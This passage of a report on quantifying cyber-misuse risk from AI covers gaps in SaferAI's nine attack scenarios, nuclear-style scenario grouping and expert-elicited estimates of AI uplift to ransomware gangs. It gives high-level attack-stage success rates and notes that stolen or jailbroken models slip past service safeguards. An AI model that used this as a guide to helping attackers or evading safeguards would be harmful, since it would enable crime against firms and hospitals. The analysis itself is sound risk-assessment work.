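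| 9 | 5 | A top state agency steals weapon and aircraft designs from a defence contractor |

Scenarios 5 and 6 are a pair, as are 7 and 8. In each pair, the actor and method are much the same, but the second target is larger and better defended. The researchers wanted to know whether AI would let attackers move up to harder targets, which they call "target uplift". If it did, the number of attackers or successful attacks should rise for the larger target as well as the smaller one.

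For ransomware, they found no clear sign of this. In their models, better AI brought more gangs to small firms but hardly any more to large ones. The result for electricity companies was mixed. More attackers turned to large companies, especially at the highest level of AI ability, but successful attacks rose less there than at small ones. These results are all estimates, and for every scenario except number 5, language models playing experts produced the uplift estimates.

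The pairs make it possible to answer a question that nine unrelated scenarios could not have answered, but they also mean that the nine scenarios cover only seven kinds of attack.

### Gaps in the nine

Placing the nine scenarios in a grid of actor tiers and target groups makes the gaps easier to see. Each number in the grid refers to a scenario.

| Actor tier | Financial and data-rich | Espionage | Infrastructure | Logistics |
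|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | | | |
| 2 | 2, 3 | | | |
| 3 | 4, 5, 6 | | | |
| 4 | | | 7, 8 | |
| 5 | | 9 | | |

Six of the nine scenarios fall in the financial and data-rich group. It makes sense to divide this group more finely than the others if most cybercrime happens there and the crimes differ from one another.

The empty logistics column is a more serious problem, because any total based on these nine scenarios would count the harm to transport and emergency services as zero. The report does not explain the omission. A lack of precedents can't be the reason, since NotPetya badly disrupted the shipping company Maersk in 2017. Perhaps the researchers thought the ransomware and sabotage scenarios could stand for attacks on a railway or an ambulance service. If so, they should have stated this, and someone would need to check whether the effects of losing ambulances for a day are similar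 to those of a day-long power cut.

The four groups contain 13 of the 16 sectors that CISA lists. Three were left out before the selection began: dams; food and agriculture; and nuclear reactors, materials and waste. Dams and nuclear plants would fit easily into the infrastructure group. Food is harder to place, since a supermarket chain resembles other commercial companies and a food-processing plant resembles a factory.

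A sector can also be poorly represented even when its group includes a scenario. Both infrastructure scenarios are attacks on electricity companies, so a power cut has to represent sabotage at a chemical plant, which might poison people nearby. The report measures all harm in dollars, which could hide this difference, although the researchers acknowledge that cyberattacks can also kill.

Each tier of actor in the grid also attacks only one group of targets, and only five of the 20 cells contain a scenario. This weakens one of the report's findings, that AI does not consistently give more help to either weaker or stronger attackers. Differences in targets and methods between the tiers could hide a real pattern. To look for one, the researchers could add a pair of scenarios in which a tier 2 group and a tier 4 group attack the same company in the same way.

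Narrow descriptions leave further gaps within a cell. Scenario 5 concerns firms with 75 to 250 employees and revenue of $10 million to $50 million, and scenario 6 concerns companies with revenue of $250 million to $1 billion. Neither fits a firm with revenue of $100 million or a dental practice with eight employees. Even the earlier example of a ransomware gang that gets into small firms by phishing has no exact match. The gang in scenario 5 gets in through a website, and the criminals in scenario 3 use phishing but sell what they steal.

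The researchers say that they often had to narrow a scenario to make its estimates more accurate, and that covering much more of the risk without losing accuracy would take many more scenarios.

### How the rules exclude new kinds of attack

The methodology paper includes a search for attacks that AI could newly allow. The cyber report's four rules don't, and its rules on past frequency and realism make such attacks less likely to be selected. For example, the report rules out amateurs attacking critical infrastructure as unrealistic, although help from AI might make this realistic.

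The way the researchers measure uplift creates a similar difficulty. They define the increase in the volume of attacks as a ratio:

volume uplift = (actors with AI × attempts per actor with AI) ÷ (actors without AI × attempts per actor without AI)

For an attack that nobody attempts today, the ratio is undefined because its denominator is zero. The report gives the example of unskilled hackers attacking a uranium-processing plant. The researchers note that choosing believable numbers for such an attack is a different task from estimating how much an existing crime will grow. It is harder, but still possible. An analyst could report the increase in attempts instead of a ratio, such as 50 more a year if attempts rise from 0 to 50.

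Murray and colleagues admit that their selection favours attacks that were common in the past. They mention a possible exception suggested by experts, in which an AI agent attacks self-driving cars with an AI-driven computer worm. They argue that new attacks would probably make up only a small part of the risk over the following 12 months. This is reasonable for a 12-month forecast, but that period ends in December 2026, and the argument does not extend to later years.

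The report gives only general rules for excluding combinations, and does not record which rule removed which combination. The researchers revised their list several times with four cybersecurity experts, who may well have had good reasons for each exclusion. A record of each exclusion, like the one the IAEA asks for, would let other teams reconsider a scenario such as the amateur's attack on infrastructure when a new model made it more plausible.

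### What each list can support

SaferAI's researchers objected to DeepMind's list because phishing is only one step in an attack. The objection applies to other entries too. Rodriguez and colleagues sort individual techniques by stage, putting man-in-the-middle attacks and cross-site scripting under delivery and SQL injection under exploitation. Steps like these don't cause a fixed amount of harm. In SaferAI's scenarios, phishing leads to a diverted payment in one case and to a market in stolen passwords in another, so an analyst calculating the risk from "phishing" would not know which loss to use.

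A list of steps is often more useful for designing tests than a list of outcomes, because an evaluator needs a specific task to give a model, such as "write a convincing email to this employee" rather than "cause a million people to lose power". DeepMind's list and its bottlenecks can help developers decide which abilities to test and defenders decide which stages of an attack to make harder. They cannot be used to predict how many attacks will occur or how much damage they will do.

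SaferAI's scenarios run from an actor to a harm, so they can support an estimate of risk and comparisons within a scenario, such as which step AI helps with most. The researchers advise against basing decisions on their exact figures, which they think are better suited to setting priorities. Because of the gaps, the nine scenarios cannot provide the total risk estimate that a release decision needs. The scenarios will also become outdated. The report notes that Cl0p, a ransomware group known for both stealing and locking files, increasingly steals files without locking them, which would already make it a poorer match for scenario 6.

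Agreement between the two lists is weak evidence that either is complete. SaferAI started from DeepMind's seven types, so anything missing from Google's records could easily be missing from both. Attacks through a supplier may be an example. None of DeepMind's seven types or SaferAI's nine scenarios is about them, even though SolarWinds was one of DeepMind's thirteen cases and SaferAI cites a campaign in which spies reached many organisations through the companies that managed their computers.

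Even a scenario that runs from actor to harm can stop too early. In scenario 3, the criminals finish once the stolen passwords are on sale, but most of the harm comes later, when somebody uses them. The researchers added a rough estimate for one possible use, ransomware. A buyer could also use the passwords to steal data, as in scenario 2, so extending scenario 3 to every possible use would count some of the same harm twice. The researchers suggest linking their models instead, so that the sale of a password in one scenario becomes the first step of an attack in another.

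## Grouping scenarios that lead to similar harm

A team that has chosen its scenarios may still have too many to study closely. Estimating the harm from one attack on a hospital can take weeks of work on patient numbers, repair times and costs. If twenty of the chosen scenarios end with a hospital losing its records for a few days, the team can make one estimate and use it for all twenty. This works only if the scenarios are alike in the ways that affect the harm. Nuclear engineers have spent decades working out which similarities matter for this kind of grouping.

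### How nuclear analysts group accidents

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), better known as NUREG-1150, estimates the risk from severe accidents at five American nuclear plants. One of its appendices, *An Example Risk Calculation*, traces a single accident at the Surry plant in Virginia through the whole analysis.

The accident starts with an initiating event, Surry's loss of power from the grid. Analysts group initiating events before they do anything else. The IAEA's current guidance, *Development and Application of Level 1 Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (2024), allows events to be grouped only if four things are the same or very similar: how the accident would unfold, what the safety systems would have to achieve, how the event affects those systems, and what the operators would have to do.

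Each group of initiating events can lead to many sequences. In the Surry example, two emergency generators do not start, a relief valve sticks open and wastes cooling water, and the operators do not open a valve to a backup tank. This sequence covers 216 combinations of failures. For example, a generator might be faulty or out of service for maintenance. The reason affects how likely the accident is, but the plant has no power either way, so the NRC groups these combinations together.

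The analysts then sort the sequences into plant damage states, which describe the plant's condition as the water level falls below the top of the nuclear fuel. At Surry, a seven-letter code records facts such as whether the cooling circuit is intact and whether the emergency pumps would work if power came back. Sequences with the same code go into the same damage state. The NRC found 25 damage states frequent enough to analyse and combined them into seven groups.

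From there, an event tree of 71 questions covers what could happen next, such as whether power returns in time and whether the building around the reactor holds. The tree has too many paths to follow separately, so a computer program puts paths that match on 11 characteristics into one bin. For each bin, the analysts estimate how much radioactive material escapes, when, and from what height. They repeat the analysis 200 times with different values for the uncertain quantities, which produces 18,591 estimated releases.

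To estimate the harm from one release, the NRC had to model about 130 weather situations for each of 16 wind directions. Doing this for every release would have taken nearly 39 million calculations. The NRC sorted the releases into 52 subgroups by how many early deaths and later cancer deaths they could cause, and by whether people nearby would have time to leave. It then calculated the harm from one average release per subgroup, weighted toward the more frequent releases, which cut the work to about 108,000 calculations.

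| What the NRC grouped at Surry | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations of failures in the example sequence | 216 | 1 sequence |
| Plant damage states | 25 | 7 groups |
| Releases | 18,591 | 52 subgroups |

Many nuclear analyses stop at the release of radioactive material. The last stage would estimate harm to the public. In comments to the IAEA (2025), ENISS, which represents European nuclear operators, said that regulators generally require the earlier stages but that there was no consensus for recommending the last one. Misuse analysts can't leave out that stage, because they want to compare harm.

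### What each stage needs to know

The NRC's analysts had the people who would use each group define it. The specialists who built the event tree chose the characteristics of the damage states, because they knew what information the tree would need. Similarly, whoever estimates the harm from hospital attacks should decide how to sort them. They probably need to know whether the backups survived and how many hospitals are affected, but probably not whether the gang got in with a phishing email or a stolen password.

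That detail still matters for estimating how often attacks succeed, and the NRC's method keeps it. In simplified form, its equation adds up the following product over every route through the analysis:

risk = Σ f(initiating event) × P(damage state) × P(bin) × P(subgroup) × C(subgroup)

Here f is a yearly frequency, each P is the probability of reaching that stage from the one before, and C is the harm calculated for the subgroup. The last probability is 1 if the bin belongs to the subgroup and 0 if it does not. Each route has its own frequency, and routes in the same subgroup share only C.

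A misuse team can group scenarios for the harm estimate alone. It can estimate separately how often gangs succeed by phishing and by buying passwords, and how much AI helps with each, then multiply both results by a single figure for the harm to one hospital with intact backups. This is safer than choosing one gang to represent the other in every respect, and it saves most of the effort if estimating harm is the slow part. If estimating uplift is slower, because it needs a panel of experts for every step, the team may have to group scenarios for that stage too.

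### What averaging hides

The NRC first divided the 11,771 releases that could cause only later cancers into six groups, then merged them into three because some were too rare or too mild to justify separate calculations. One final group therefore contained releases with sorting scores from just under 3 cancer deaths to about 5,000. The release in the worked example had a score of 2.7, but the average release that represented it led to about 110 deaths.

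Using the average for a group of releases adds little error to the estimate of total harm. Cancer deaths rise almost in proportion to the amount released, so the average overstates the harm from some releases and understates it for others by about the same amount. The average is a worse guide to how often the largest losses occur, because it greatly understates the most harmful releases in the group.

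Early deaths do not rise in proportion to dose, because a dose below a certain level kills nobody soon after the accident. If analysts averaged many small releases with one large one, the average release could give a dose below that level, and they would predict no early deaths. The NRC avoided this by separating the releases that could cause early deaths from those that could not before averaging.

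Attacks on hospitals may have a similar threshold. Suppose nine attacks each disable a hospital's computers for one day and a tenth disables them for 41 days, an average of five days. If staff can work safely on paper for a week, an attack of average length would harm no patients, but the tenth would harm them for nearly five weeks. An analyst should look for such a threshold first and put scenarios on either side of it into different groups.

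### Rules from current nuclear guidance

Under the IAEA's 2024 guide, when the events in a group differ slightly, the safety systems must meet the strictest requirement of any event in the group, and the analysis must cover the worst of the group's possible consequences. The IAEA also warns against groups that introduce undue pessimism. Together, the rule and the warning favour narrow groups, since a wide group forces analysts to treat many mild events as severe.

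The guide keeps some events in separate groups even when they look similar. An accident in which radioactive material can bypass the containment building should not be grouped with one in which the building still works. Analysts should also avoid grouping an event that affects one reactor with an event that affects several at once.

IAEA's *Development and Application of Level 2 Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (2025), a companion guide to the later stages, includes a simple check that no sequence has been lost or counted twice. The frequencies of all the damage states should add up to the total frequency of core damage. Similarly, a misuse team can compare the total attempts across its groups with its estimate for the whole scenario space.

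If there are still too many damage states, analysts can merge similar states and study one sequence that represents them, or drop states below a chosen frequency (IAEA, 2025). Dropping states needs more care, especially if they could lead to an early or large release, and analysts must show that it does not seriously understate the risk. They should also record every simplification that grouping introduced.

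### Three tests of a good group

A good group contains misuse scenarios that cause similar harm, call for a similar response, and change in a similar way when criminals gain help from AI. The nuclear rules cover the first two criteria. The third is specific to misuse, because a misuse team wants to know how risk changes as well as how large it is.

How similar the harm must be depends on the decision. Attacks that cost $200 million and $600 million can share a group if the developer's limit is $10 billion per event. They need separate groups if the limit is $500 million, because using one attack to represent both would lead the team to treat both as above the limit or both as below it. The team should make this comparison in every unit of harm it records.

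Scenarios that cause equal harm can need different responses. A firm might lose $50,000 because an employee paid a forged invoice, or because a gang locked its files. A bank may be able to recall the payment if the firm reports the fraud quickly, but it can't recover the files. A plan for both must include calling the bank and keeping backups, so a team that studied only one scenario would miss one of these measures.

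AI can affect two scenarios differently even when the harm and the response are the same. Suppose phishing and dishonest employees each lead to $2 million a year in ransomware losses. A new model triples the losses from phishing but doesn't change the losses from dishonest employees, who already have access. The true increase is $4 million a year. If phishing is used to represent both scenarios, the estimated increase is $8 million, and if dishonest employees are used, it is zero.

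The IAEA's two exclusions also have close parallels in AI misuse. A gang that steals a model, or downloads an open-weight one, can bypass filters and account bans that apply only to a company's own service. Its attack may look identical to a paying customer's, but no safeguard on the service can stop it, so the two need separate groups. An attack on a software supplier that reaches a thousand firms in one night corresponds to an accident at several reactors. A thousand separate attacks might cost as much, but repair companies could deal with them one by one.

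### Six scenarios in three groups

An invented example shows how the choice of representative changes the result. Harm is in millions of dollars.

| Scenario | Frequency per year | Harm per event | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| B | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| C | 0.5 | 40 | 20 |
| D | 0.3 | 60 | 18 |
| E | 0.01 | 2,000 | 20 |
| F | 0.002 | 10,000 | 20 |

The total is $116 million a year. Suppose the team can make only three harm estimates, so it groups A with B, C with D, and E with F. It adds the frequencies within each group, which gives 16, 0.8 and 0.012 events a year, and multiplies each sum by a single harm figure for the group. That figure could be the average harm weighted by frequency, the harm from the most frequent scenario, or the harm from the worst scenario.

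| Harm figure for each group | Group AB | Group CD | Group EF | Expected harm per year | Yearly frequency of a loss above 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | – | – | – | 116 | 0.002 |
| Weighted average | 2.375 | 47.5 | 3,333 | 116 | 0 |
| Most frequent member | 2 | 40 | 2,000 | 88 | 0 |
| Worst member | 3 | 60 | 10,000 | 216 | 0.012 |

The weighted average always keeps the correct total. But it replaces E and F with a $3.3 billion event that matches neither, and removes the possibility of a loss above $5 billion. Using the worst members makes such a loss six times too frequent, about once in 83 years instead of once in 500. It also nearly doubles the expected harm, mostly because it treats E as if it were F. A bounding scenario would have the same effect in any group where the worst member is rare.

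Whether the errors matter depends on where the limit is. All three methods give the right frequency for losses above $1 billion, because only E and F exceed that figure. For losses above $2.5 billion, the average is wrong in the other direction and gives a frequency six times too high.

A team that cares most about disasters could instead use its three estimates for E, F, and a single group containing A, B, C and D. The weighted average would still give a total of 116, and the frequency of a loss above $5 billion would be exactly right. However, the table would omit medium losses. Events above $30 million happen about 0.8 times a year, mostly because of C and D, but the table would show only 0.012.

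Dropping F because it is rare would be worse than any of these groupings. It accounts for about one in 8,400 of the events in the table, but it causes 17% of the expected harm and every loss above $5 billion.

### Grouping by judgement and by k-medoids

Most teams group scenarios by judgement. They choose the characteristics that matter, describe every scenario in those terms, and put scenarios with matching descriptions together, as the NRC did with its letter codes. SaferAI's researchers also used judgement when they merged critical sectors into four groups of targets. Anyone can check this kind of grouping rule by reading it. But with eighty scenarios and six characteristics, few descriptions will match exactly, and people then disagree about which differences to ignore.

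A computer can make those choices consistently if the team first says how different any two scenarios are. K-medoids is a standard statistical method for doing this. It works as follows:

1. The team describes each scenario on a few dimensions, such as harm, target and method.
2. It defines a distance between any two scenarios, usually by adding up their differences on each dimension after multiplying each by a weight.
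3. It chooses k, the number of groups it can afford to study.
4. The program picks k scenarios as centres and assigns every other scenario to the nearest one.
5. It swaps centres for other scenarios as long as a swap reduces the total distance from all scenarios to their centres.

The final centres are called medoids, and each one represents its group. A medoid is always a real scenario from the list, which is useful for misuse because scenarios can't be sensibly averaged. The NRC could average its releases because they consist of numbers, but averaging an amateur and an intelligence agency wouldn't produce a coherent attacker.

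The weights largely determine the groups. Suppose a program must sort four attacks by a gang into two groups, with one attack for each combination of target (a hospital or a law firm) and method (phishing or a software flaw). Two attacks score 0 on target if they match and 1 if they differ, and the same applies to method. If target has a weight of 0.7 and method 0.3, grouping by target gives the lowest total distance, 0.6, compared with 1.4 for grouping by method. If the weights are swapped, so are the totals, and the program groups the attacks by method. The data are the same both times, so the team decided the grouping when it set the weights.

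Even with a single dimension, the team has to choose how to measure it. These are the best three groups for the six scenarios under different measures of distance:

| Distance between two scenarios | Best three groups |
|---|---|
| Difference in dollars | ABCD, E, F |
| Ratio of harms (difference in logarithms) | AB, CD, EF |
| Difference in dollars, multiplied by the frequency of the scenario that is not the centre | AB, CD, EF |

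If the program compares harms by their difference in dollars, the $8 billion gap between E and F is so large that the program uses two of its three groups for them. If it compares harms by ratio, it separates B from C instead, because C is more than thirteen times as harmful as B, while F is five times as harmful as E.

The total frequency-weighted distance is always at least as large as the error in expected harm that comes from replacing each scenario with its centre. In the example, where the centres are A, C and E, the total is 28, which equals the gap between the true expected harm of 116 and the estimate of 88. The total also helps the team choose k. The smallest possible total is about 52 with two groups, 28 with three, 12 with four and 6 with five, so a fourth group cuts the total by more than half, but a fifth cuts it by only another 6. Frequency-weighted distance does not help a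 team that wants to know how often disasters happen. For that, measuring distance in plain dollars or giving F its own group would work better.

K-medoids is probably most useful as a check on the team's judgement. If the groups stay the same under several reasonable sets of weights, the team can be fairly confident in them. If a scenario keeps moving between groups, the team should look at it closely and perhaps study it separately. The method cannot show that a dimension is missing, and it only groups the scenarios the team has listed.

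### The US National Planning Scenarios

In the years after the September 2001 attacks, the US government wrote 15 National Planning Scenarios so that federal, state and local officials would prepare for the same emergencies. Most were terrorist attacks. Writing a separate plan for each scenario would have repeated a lot of work, so officials later grouped them into eight sets. The biological set had four scenarios (anthrax, plague, contaminated food and a foreign animal disease), the chemical set had four, and the natural disaster set had two (an earthquake and a hurricane). A bombing, a nuclear explosion, a radiological attack, a cyberattack and pandemic influenza each had a separate set.

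The sets mostly follow the cause of an emergency, which makes it easy to decide which agency should lead. They are less good at grouping emergencies that cause similar harm and need similar responses. Plague can spread from person to person and anthrax generally does not, so only plague calls for isolating patients. A foreign animal disease may kill no people, and its main responders are vets. Earthquakes and hurricanes both leave people without homes or power, but people usually have days of warning before a hurricane and almost none before an earthquake. The NRC used a similar difference when it split its releases by the time available to evacuate.

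A set can also be too broad because it contains too few scenarios. With only one cyberattack scenario, planners had no other to compare it with, even though a bank that cannot process payments needs very different help from a city without electricity.

### When influenza represented every pandemic

Britain's reliance on an influenza scenario was also a grouping mistake, because planners used one disease to represent nearly all pandemics. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) thought it understandable to prioritise influenza, which was and still is the biggest predictable threat from a pathogen. In terms of the six-scenario example, planners chose the most frequent member of the group.

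Even within the influenza group, pandemics varied widely in severity. The 1918–1920 pandemic killed an estimated 228,000 people in the UK, while the 2009–2010 pandemic, according to the Inquiry, had much less impact than a normal flu season. Preparing for a severe influenza pandemic covered this range, but only for influenza.

The risk assessments left out a coronavirus pandemic, although health authorities had stopped SARS in 2003 by isolating patients and tracing their contacts, and MERS had caused outbreaks since 2012. The Inquiry's report, as quoted in City AM's *Covid-19 Inquiry*, says that these diseases had made such a pandemic foreseeable, and calls the omission "a fundamental error".

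A separate coronavirus scenario would have raised questions that influenza did not. Flu has antiviral drugs and a new vaccine every year, but in early 2020 there was neither a vaccine nor a proven drug for Covid-19. Officials would have had to ask how many contacts the country could trace in a week. According to NHS Providers (2024), which represents health service organisations in England, the Inquiry also found that planning concentrated on dealing with a disease's impact. That flaw is connected to the reliance on influenza, because planners who expect a disease to spread whatever they do will mostly prepare to treat the sick.

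The chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) concluded that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". A plan for another coronavirus, such as SARS, would have added isolation and contact tracing to the list of things to prepare, although many of its details would have been wrong because SARS spread less easily than Covid-19. A second representative scenario only needs to add to that list. Vaccine researchers reason similarly when they study one prototype virus from each family.

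A team can check its own groups for the same mistake before relying on them. For each scenario in a group, it lists what people would have to do during and after the attack, then crosses out everything already in the plan for the representative scenario. Anything left is a reason to split the group or add to the plan.

### What to group AI misuse by

AI developers have no equivalent of the plant damage state, a standard description that analysts use to sort scenarios. At least four kinds of description could fill this role, and each suits a different decision.

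| Group by | Members share | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | The kind and size of loss | Estimating total risk before a release, and planning for emergencies |
| Bottleneck | The step where AI would help most | Setting capability thresholds and choosing tests |
| Actor tier | Skill, money and time | Deciding how hard evaluators should push a model, and who may have access |
| Safeguard | The measure that would stop the attack | Testing safeguards and deciding which to pay for |

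Grouping scenarios by harm is closest to the NRC's method and is the natural choice for adding up risk. If a gang locks a hospital's computer systems, the damage is the same whether or not it used a language model, so one careful estimate of that damage can serve many scenarios. But like any list of outcomes, this grouping gives little guidance on what to test.

Grouping by bottleneck is better for choosing tests. Cheating a pensioner by phone and talking a help desk into a password reset cause very different harm, but one test of a model's conversational ability would help assess both. A developer could then set a single capability threshold for that ability, based on the most serious harm it makes possible. These groups go out of date fastest, since bottlenecks change as AI improves. They also overlap if an attack has several bottlenecks, so adding up their risks would count some scenarios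 more than once unless each scenario is first assigned to one group.

Actor tiers are easier to keep stable because RAND's five levels of skill and money describe people rather than models. They suit evaluation decisions, since the actor's resources determine what help a tester should give the model. They can also help a company decide which features to reserve for verified customers. But they are poor groups for estimating harm, because attacks in the same tier can cause different losses and need different repairs. SaferAI's third tier, for example, includes both a gang that locks a company's files and a group that floods a bank's website with traffic.

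Grouping by safeguard is the most practical choice for a team deciding how to spend its budget. If one filter would hinder thirty scenarios and another only two, the first is probably worth testing more thoroughly, unless the two are much more harmful. But these groups assume that the safeguard works. A scenario grouped under "stopped by the filter" belongs in another group if someone steals the model or finds a jailbreak, so each group should include at least one scenario in which the safeguard has failed.

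The choice of scheme changes how SaferAI's nine scenarios are grouped. Grouping by harm puts the criminals who threaten to publish private data near the two ransomware gangs, who also steal data. Grouping by actor tier puts those criminals with the small group that sells stolen passwords. The password sellers could instead join the amateur who diverts an invoice if scenarios are grouped by bottleneck, since both depend on phishing. The two attacks on electricity companies would probably stay together under all four schemes, although a developer whose limit falls between the losses from the two attacks would have to separate them.

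A team can group the same scenarios differently for each decision if it gives every scenario a short code, as the NRC did, that records its harm, bottleneck, actor tier and main safeguard. A ransomware attack on a hospital might have the code "patients harmed, phishing, tier 3, account ban". Each code takes a few minutes to write. The codes also make disagreements visible, because two analysts who give the same scenario different codes have probably imagined different attacks.

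## Estimating harm from the chosen scenarios

Grouping scenarios means a team needs only one harm estimate per group. Each estimate requires a baseline, evidence of what AI can do, and a way to convert that evidence into an estimate of loss. The best example is SaferAI's fifth scenario, in which a gang breaks into a small or medium-sized firm through its website, because it is the only one of SaferAI's nine scenarios for which human experts estimated the uplift.

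### A baseline from past data

SaferAI's researchers first estimated the yearly harm gangs would cause without useful help from AI. They drew on figures from police, government agencies, security companies and the press, mostly from before criminals widely used AI. They assumed ten gangs of about ten people, each making 200 attempts a year. A gang has to complete nine steps to succeed, and each percentage below applies only if the earlier steps worked.

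| Step | Low estimate | Most likely | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting in through the website | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Running malicious code | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| Exploring the network | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Moving to other machines | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Collecting data | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| Controlling the malware from outside | 80% | 90% | 100% |
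| Sending the data out | 70% | 85% | 90% |
| Locking the files | 60% | 80% | 90% |

The most likely values multiply to 6.4%. A successful attack costs the firm about $815,000, of which $650,000 is the cost of recovery and $165,000 is ransom. The ransom figure is low because the researchers assumed that only 30% of firms pay, at an average of $550,000. An analyst who counted only what the criminals earn would miss four-fifths of the harm. The yearly total, with the loss rounded to $0.8 million, is:

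10 gangs × 200 attempts × 6.4% × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million

Some of these data are weak, because gangs rarely publish their failures and costs change quickly. In one survey the researchers used, the average recovery cost for firms of all sizes fell from $2.83 million to $1.53 million in a year. A change that large could hide a substantial uplift from AI.

The researchers therefore checked whether their figures made sense together. Each gang would collect about $2.1 million a year in ransoms, or $210,000 per member before costs, which they found plausible. A check like this takes minutes and would probably expose a baseline that was wrong by a factor of ten.

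### From test scores to uplift

The next step is to choose indicators. The researchers considered more than 20 cybersecurity benchmarks and selected Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real software flaws. They matched each factor in the scenario to one of these benchmarks, then picked five tasks of increasing difficulty from each benchmark. For every task, they asked what the factor's value would be if the gang had a model that could solve that task and all the easier ones.

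This makes the estimates reusable, because a team can look up a new model's score instead of assembling another panel. It can also estimate the risk from models that don't exist yet. But the estimates depend on how closely the benchmark tasks match the crime, and neither benchmark tests whether a model can deceive people. The researchers had to link the size of the ransom to Cybench, although they doubted that the two were closely related.

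To get the estimates, they approached 43 cybersecurity experts, nine of whom agreed to take part. The panel followed the IDEA protocol, which stands for "Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate":

1. Each expert works alone, giving a range and reasons for every estimate.
2. The experts meet to discuss one another's figures. Here they met online, and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) led the discussion.
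3. Each expert makes a second, final set of estimates alone.
4. The researchers combine the results.

Because the experts work alone first, the most confident speaker can't set everyone's starting point. The discussion then reveals when two experts have understood a question differently. With ten factors and five tasks, each expert had to consider 50 cases in each round. To limit the work, the researchers did not ask about steps that already succeeded at least 85% of the time. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's later summary of the project, puts the work on this one scenario at $10,000 and eight weeks.

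The experts still made some odd estimates. One gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently without taking it into account. Another gave the same answer for all five tasks.

A better method is to measure uplift directly by comparing how well people attack a test system with and without AI. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) takes this approach. SaferAI's researchers also prefer such studies where possible, but nobody can recruit a top state agency for a realistic trial, and a trial can only measure the effect of models that already exist.

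### Combining the estimates by simulation

Multiplying all nine low estimates in the baseline table gives a success rate of about 0.1%, and multiplying the high ones gives 43%. All nine steps are very unlikely to be at the same extreme, so the researchers used Monte Carlo sampling to find a more realistic range. The computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, multiplies the values and records the result, repeating this many thousands of times.

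All the values in a run need to come from the same expert, because someone who expects AI to make break-ins much easier may also expect it to attract many more gangs. If the computer mixed factors from different experts, high and low estimates would partly cancel out, and the final range would be too narrow.

The simulation also shows why a most likely value can be a poor summary. For quantities with no natural maximum, such as the number of gangs, the researchers used a distribution whose mean is:

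mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

With invented low, most likely and high values of 2, 10 and 60 gangs, the mean is 17, well above the most likely value. Expected harm depends on the mean, so a high upper value can raise it considerably.

The researchers modelled each scenario as a Bayesian network, a diagram that records which quantities depend on which others and with what probabilities. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Yuan and Murphy, 2026) also uses Bayesian networks and includes a case study on phishing.

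### What SaferAI found

Repeating the expert study for all nine scenarios would have taken too long, so the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. These simulated experts supplied the uplift estimates for the eight scenarios that the human panel had not covered. They also estimated uplift for the fifth scenario, which the panel had covered, so that the researchers could compare the two sets of estimates.

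The human and simulated experts gave similar probabilities, differing by 6% on average and never by more than 15%. The simulated experts often gave lower figures for quantities, such as the number of gangs, by up to 70%. If two quantities are each 70% lower, their product is only 9% as large. The human experts expected much larger increases in total risk, sometimes by more than a factor of ten. Nobody knows which group's estimates are more accurate.

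In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI systems of late 2025 raised the expected harm above the baseline. The increase was largest in the scenario where an amateur diverts an invoice, because the simulated experts thought models could already write personalised emails and gather information about victims. This result should be treated with caution because neither benchmark measures those abilities.

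Expected harm fell in the other two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and espionage by a top state agency. The simulated experts thought the AI tools of the time might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But the researchers also found a statistical cause. The simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which can lower the mean even when the most likely value rises. Suppose they raised the most likely number of gangs in the invented example from 10 to 11 but narrowed the range to between 5 and 20. The mean would fall from 17 to 11.5. Part of the apparent fall in risk may therefore come from the narrower ranges rather than from anything AI does.

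For the fifth scenario, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* gives the simulated experts' totals in dollars:

| Help from AI | Low (5th percentile) | Most likely | High (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best systems of late 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| A model that can solve every task in both benchmarks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

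The most likely loss nearly doubles between the two rows. The $103 million is not comparable with the baseline of $102 million, because the table summarises a simulation with long upper ranges, while the baseline is a single multiplication of most likely values. The similarity of the two figures therefore does not show that the systems of 2025 made no difference.

In some of the nine scenarios, the increase came mainly from AI adding attackers, and in others it came mainly from AI making attacks more likely to succeed or more damaging. The number of attempts per attacker was never the main cause. According to the simulated experts' responses, criminals also need infrastructure, and making more attempts increases their risk of being caught.

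The researchers warn against using these figures for decisions and say they have not yet compared their models with real incidents. Even a ranking of the scenarios by uplift depends on simulated experts who sometimes predicted less harm from a more capable AI model. The structure is probably more useful so far than the figures, because it lets a critic replace one number and see how much the total changes.

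### Why nine totals do not give the risk of a domain

A decision-maker who added up the nine totals would leave out much of the cyber risk from AI, as the baseline for the fifth scenario shows. The researchers estimated that there were about 200 ten-person ransomware gangs and 500 smaller groups, and the scenario covers only 10 of the ten-person gangs. They put the worldwide cost of cybercrime in the hundreds of billions of dollars, so the scenario's $102 million is at most about a thousandth of it.

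The researchers checked the baseline by scaling up one part of it. The 10 gangs have about 100 members in total, out of roughly 3,000 people doing similar work. If all 3,000 earned as much as these members, ransoms worldwide would come to about $600 million a year, reasonably close to the $813 million reported for 2024. This supports the baseline for ransom payments, but doesn't show that AI would help the other 2,900 people in the same way.

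One way to estimate the risk of the whole domain is to analyse many more scenarios. At $10,000 each, a hundred would cost $1 million, which is little for a large AI company. Expert time is the harder constraint, because suitable experts are scarce and a single panel that needs eight weeks per scenario would take more than 15 years. Using a language model to simulate the experts removes that constraint, but if the model underestimates the number of attackers in every scenario, adding more scenarios won't cancel the error.

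The other way is to start from the total. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, from a research organisation that studies AI governance, is meant to provide such a baseline for deciding where a capability threshold should lie, for example at a 10% increase in cybercrime. An analyst can divide the total among types of crime and apply a separate uplift to each:

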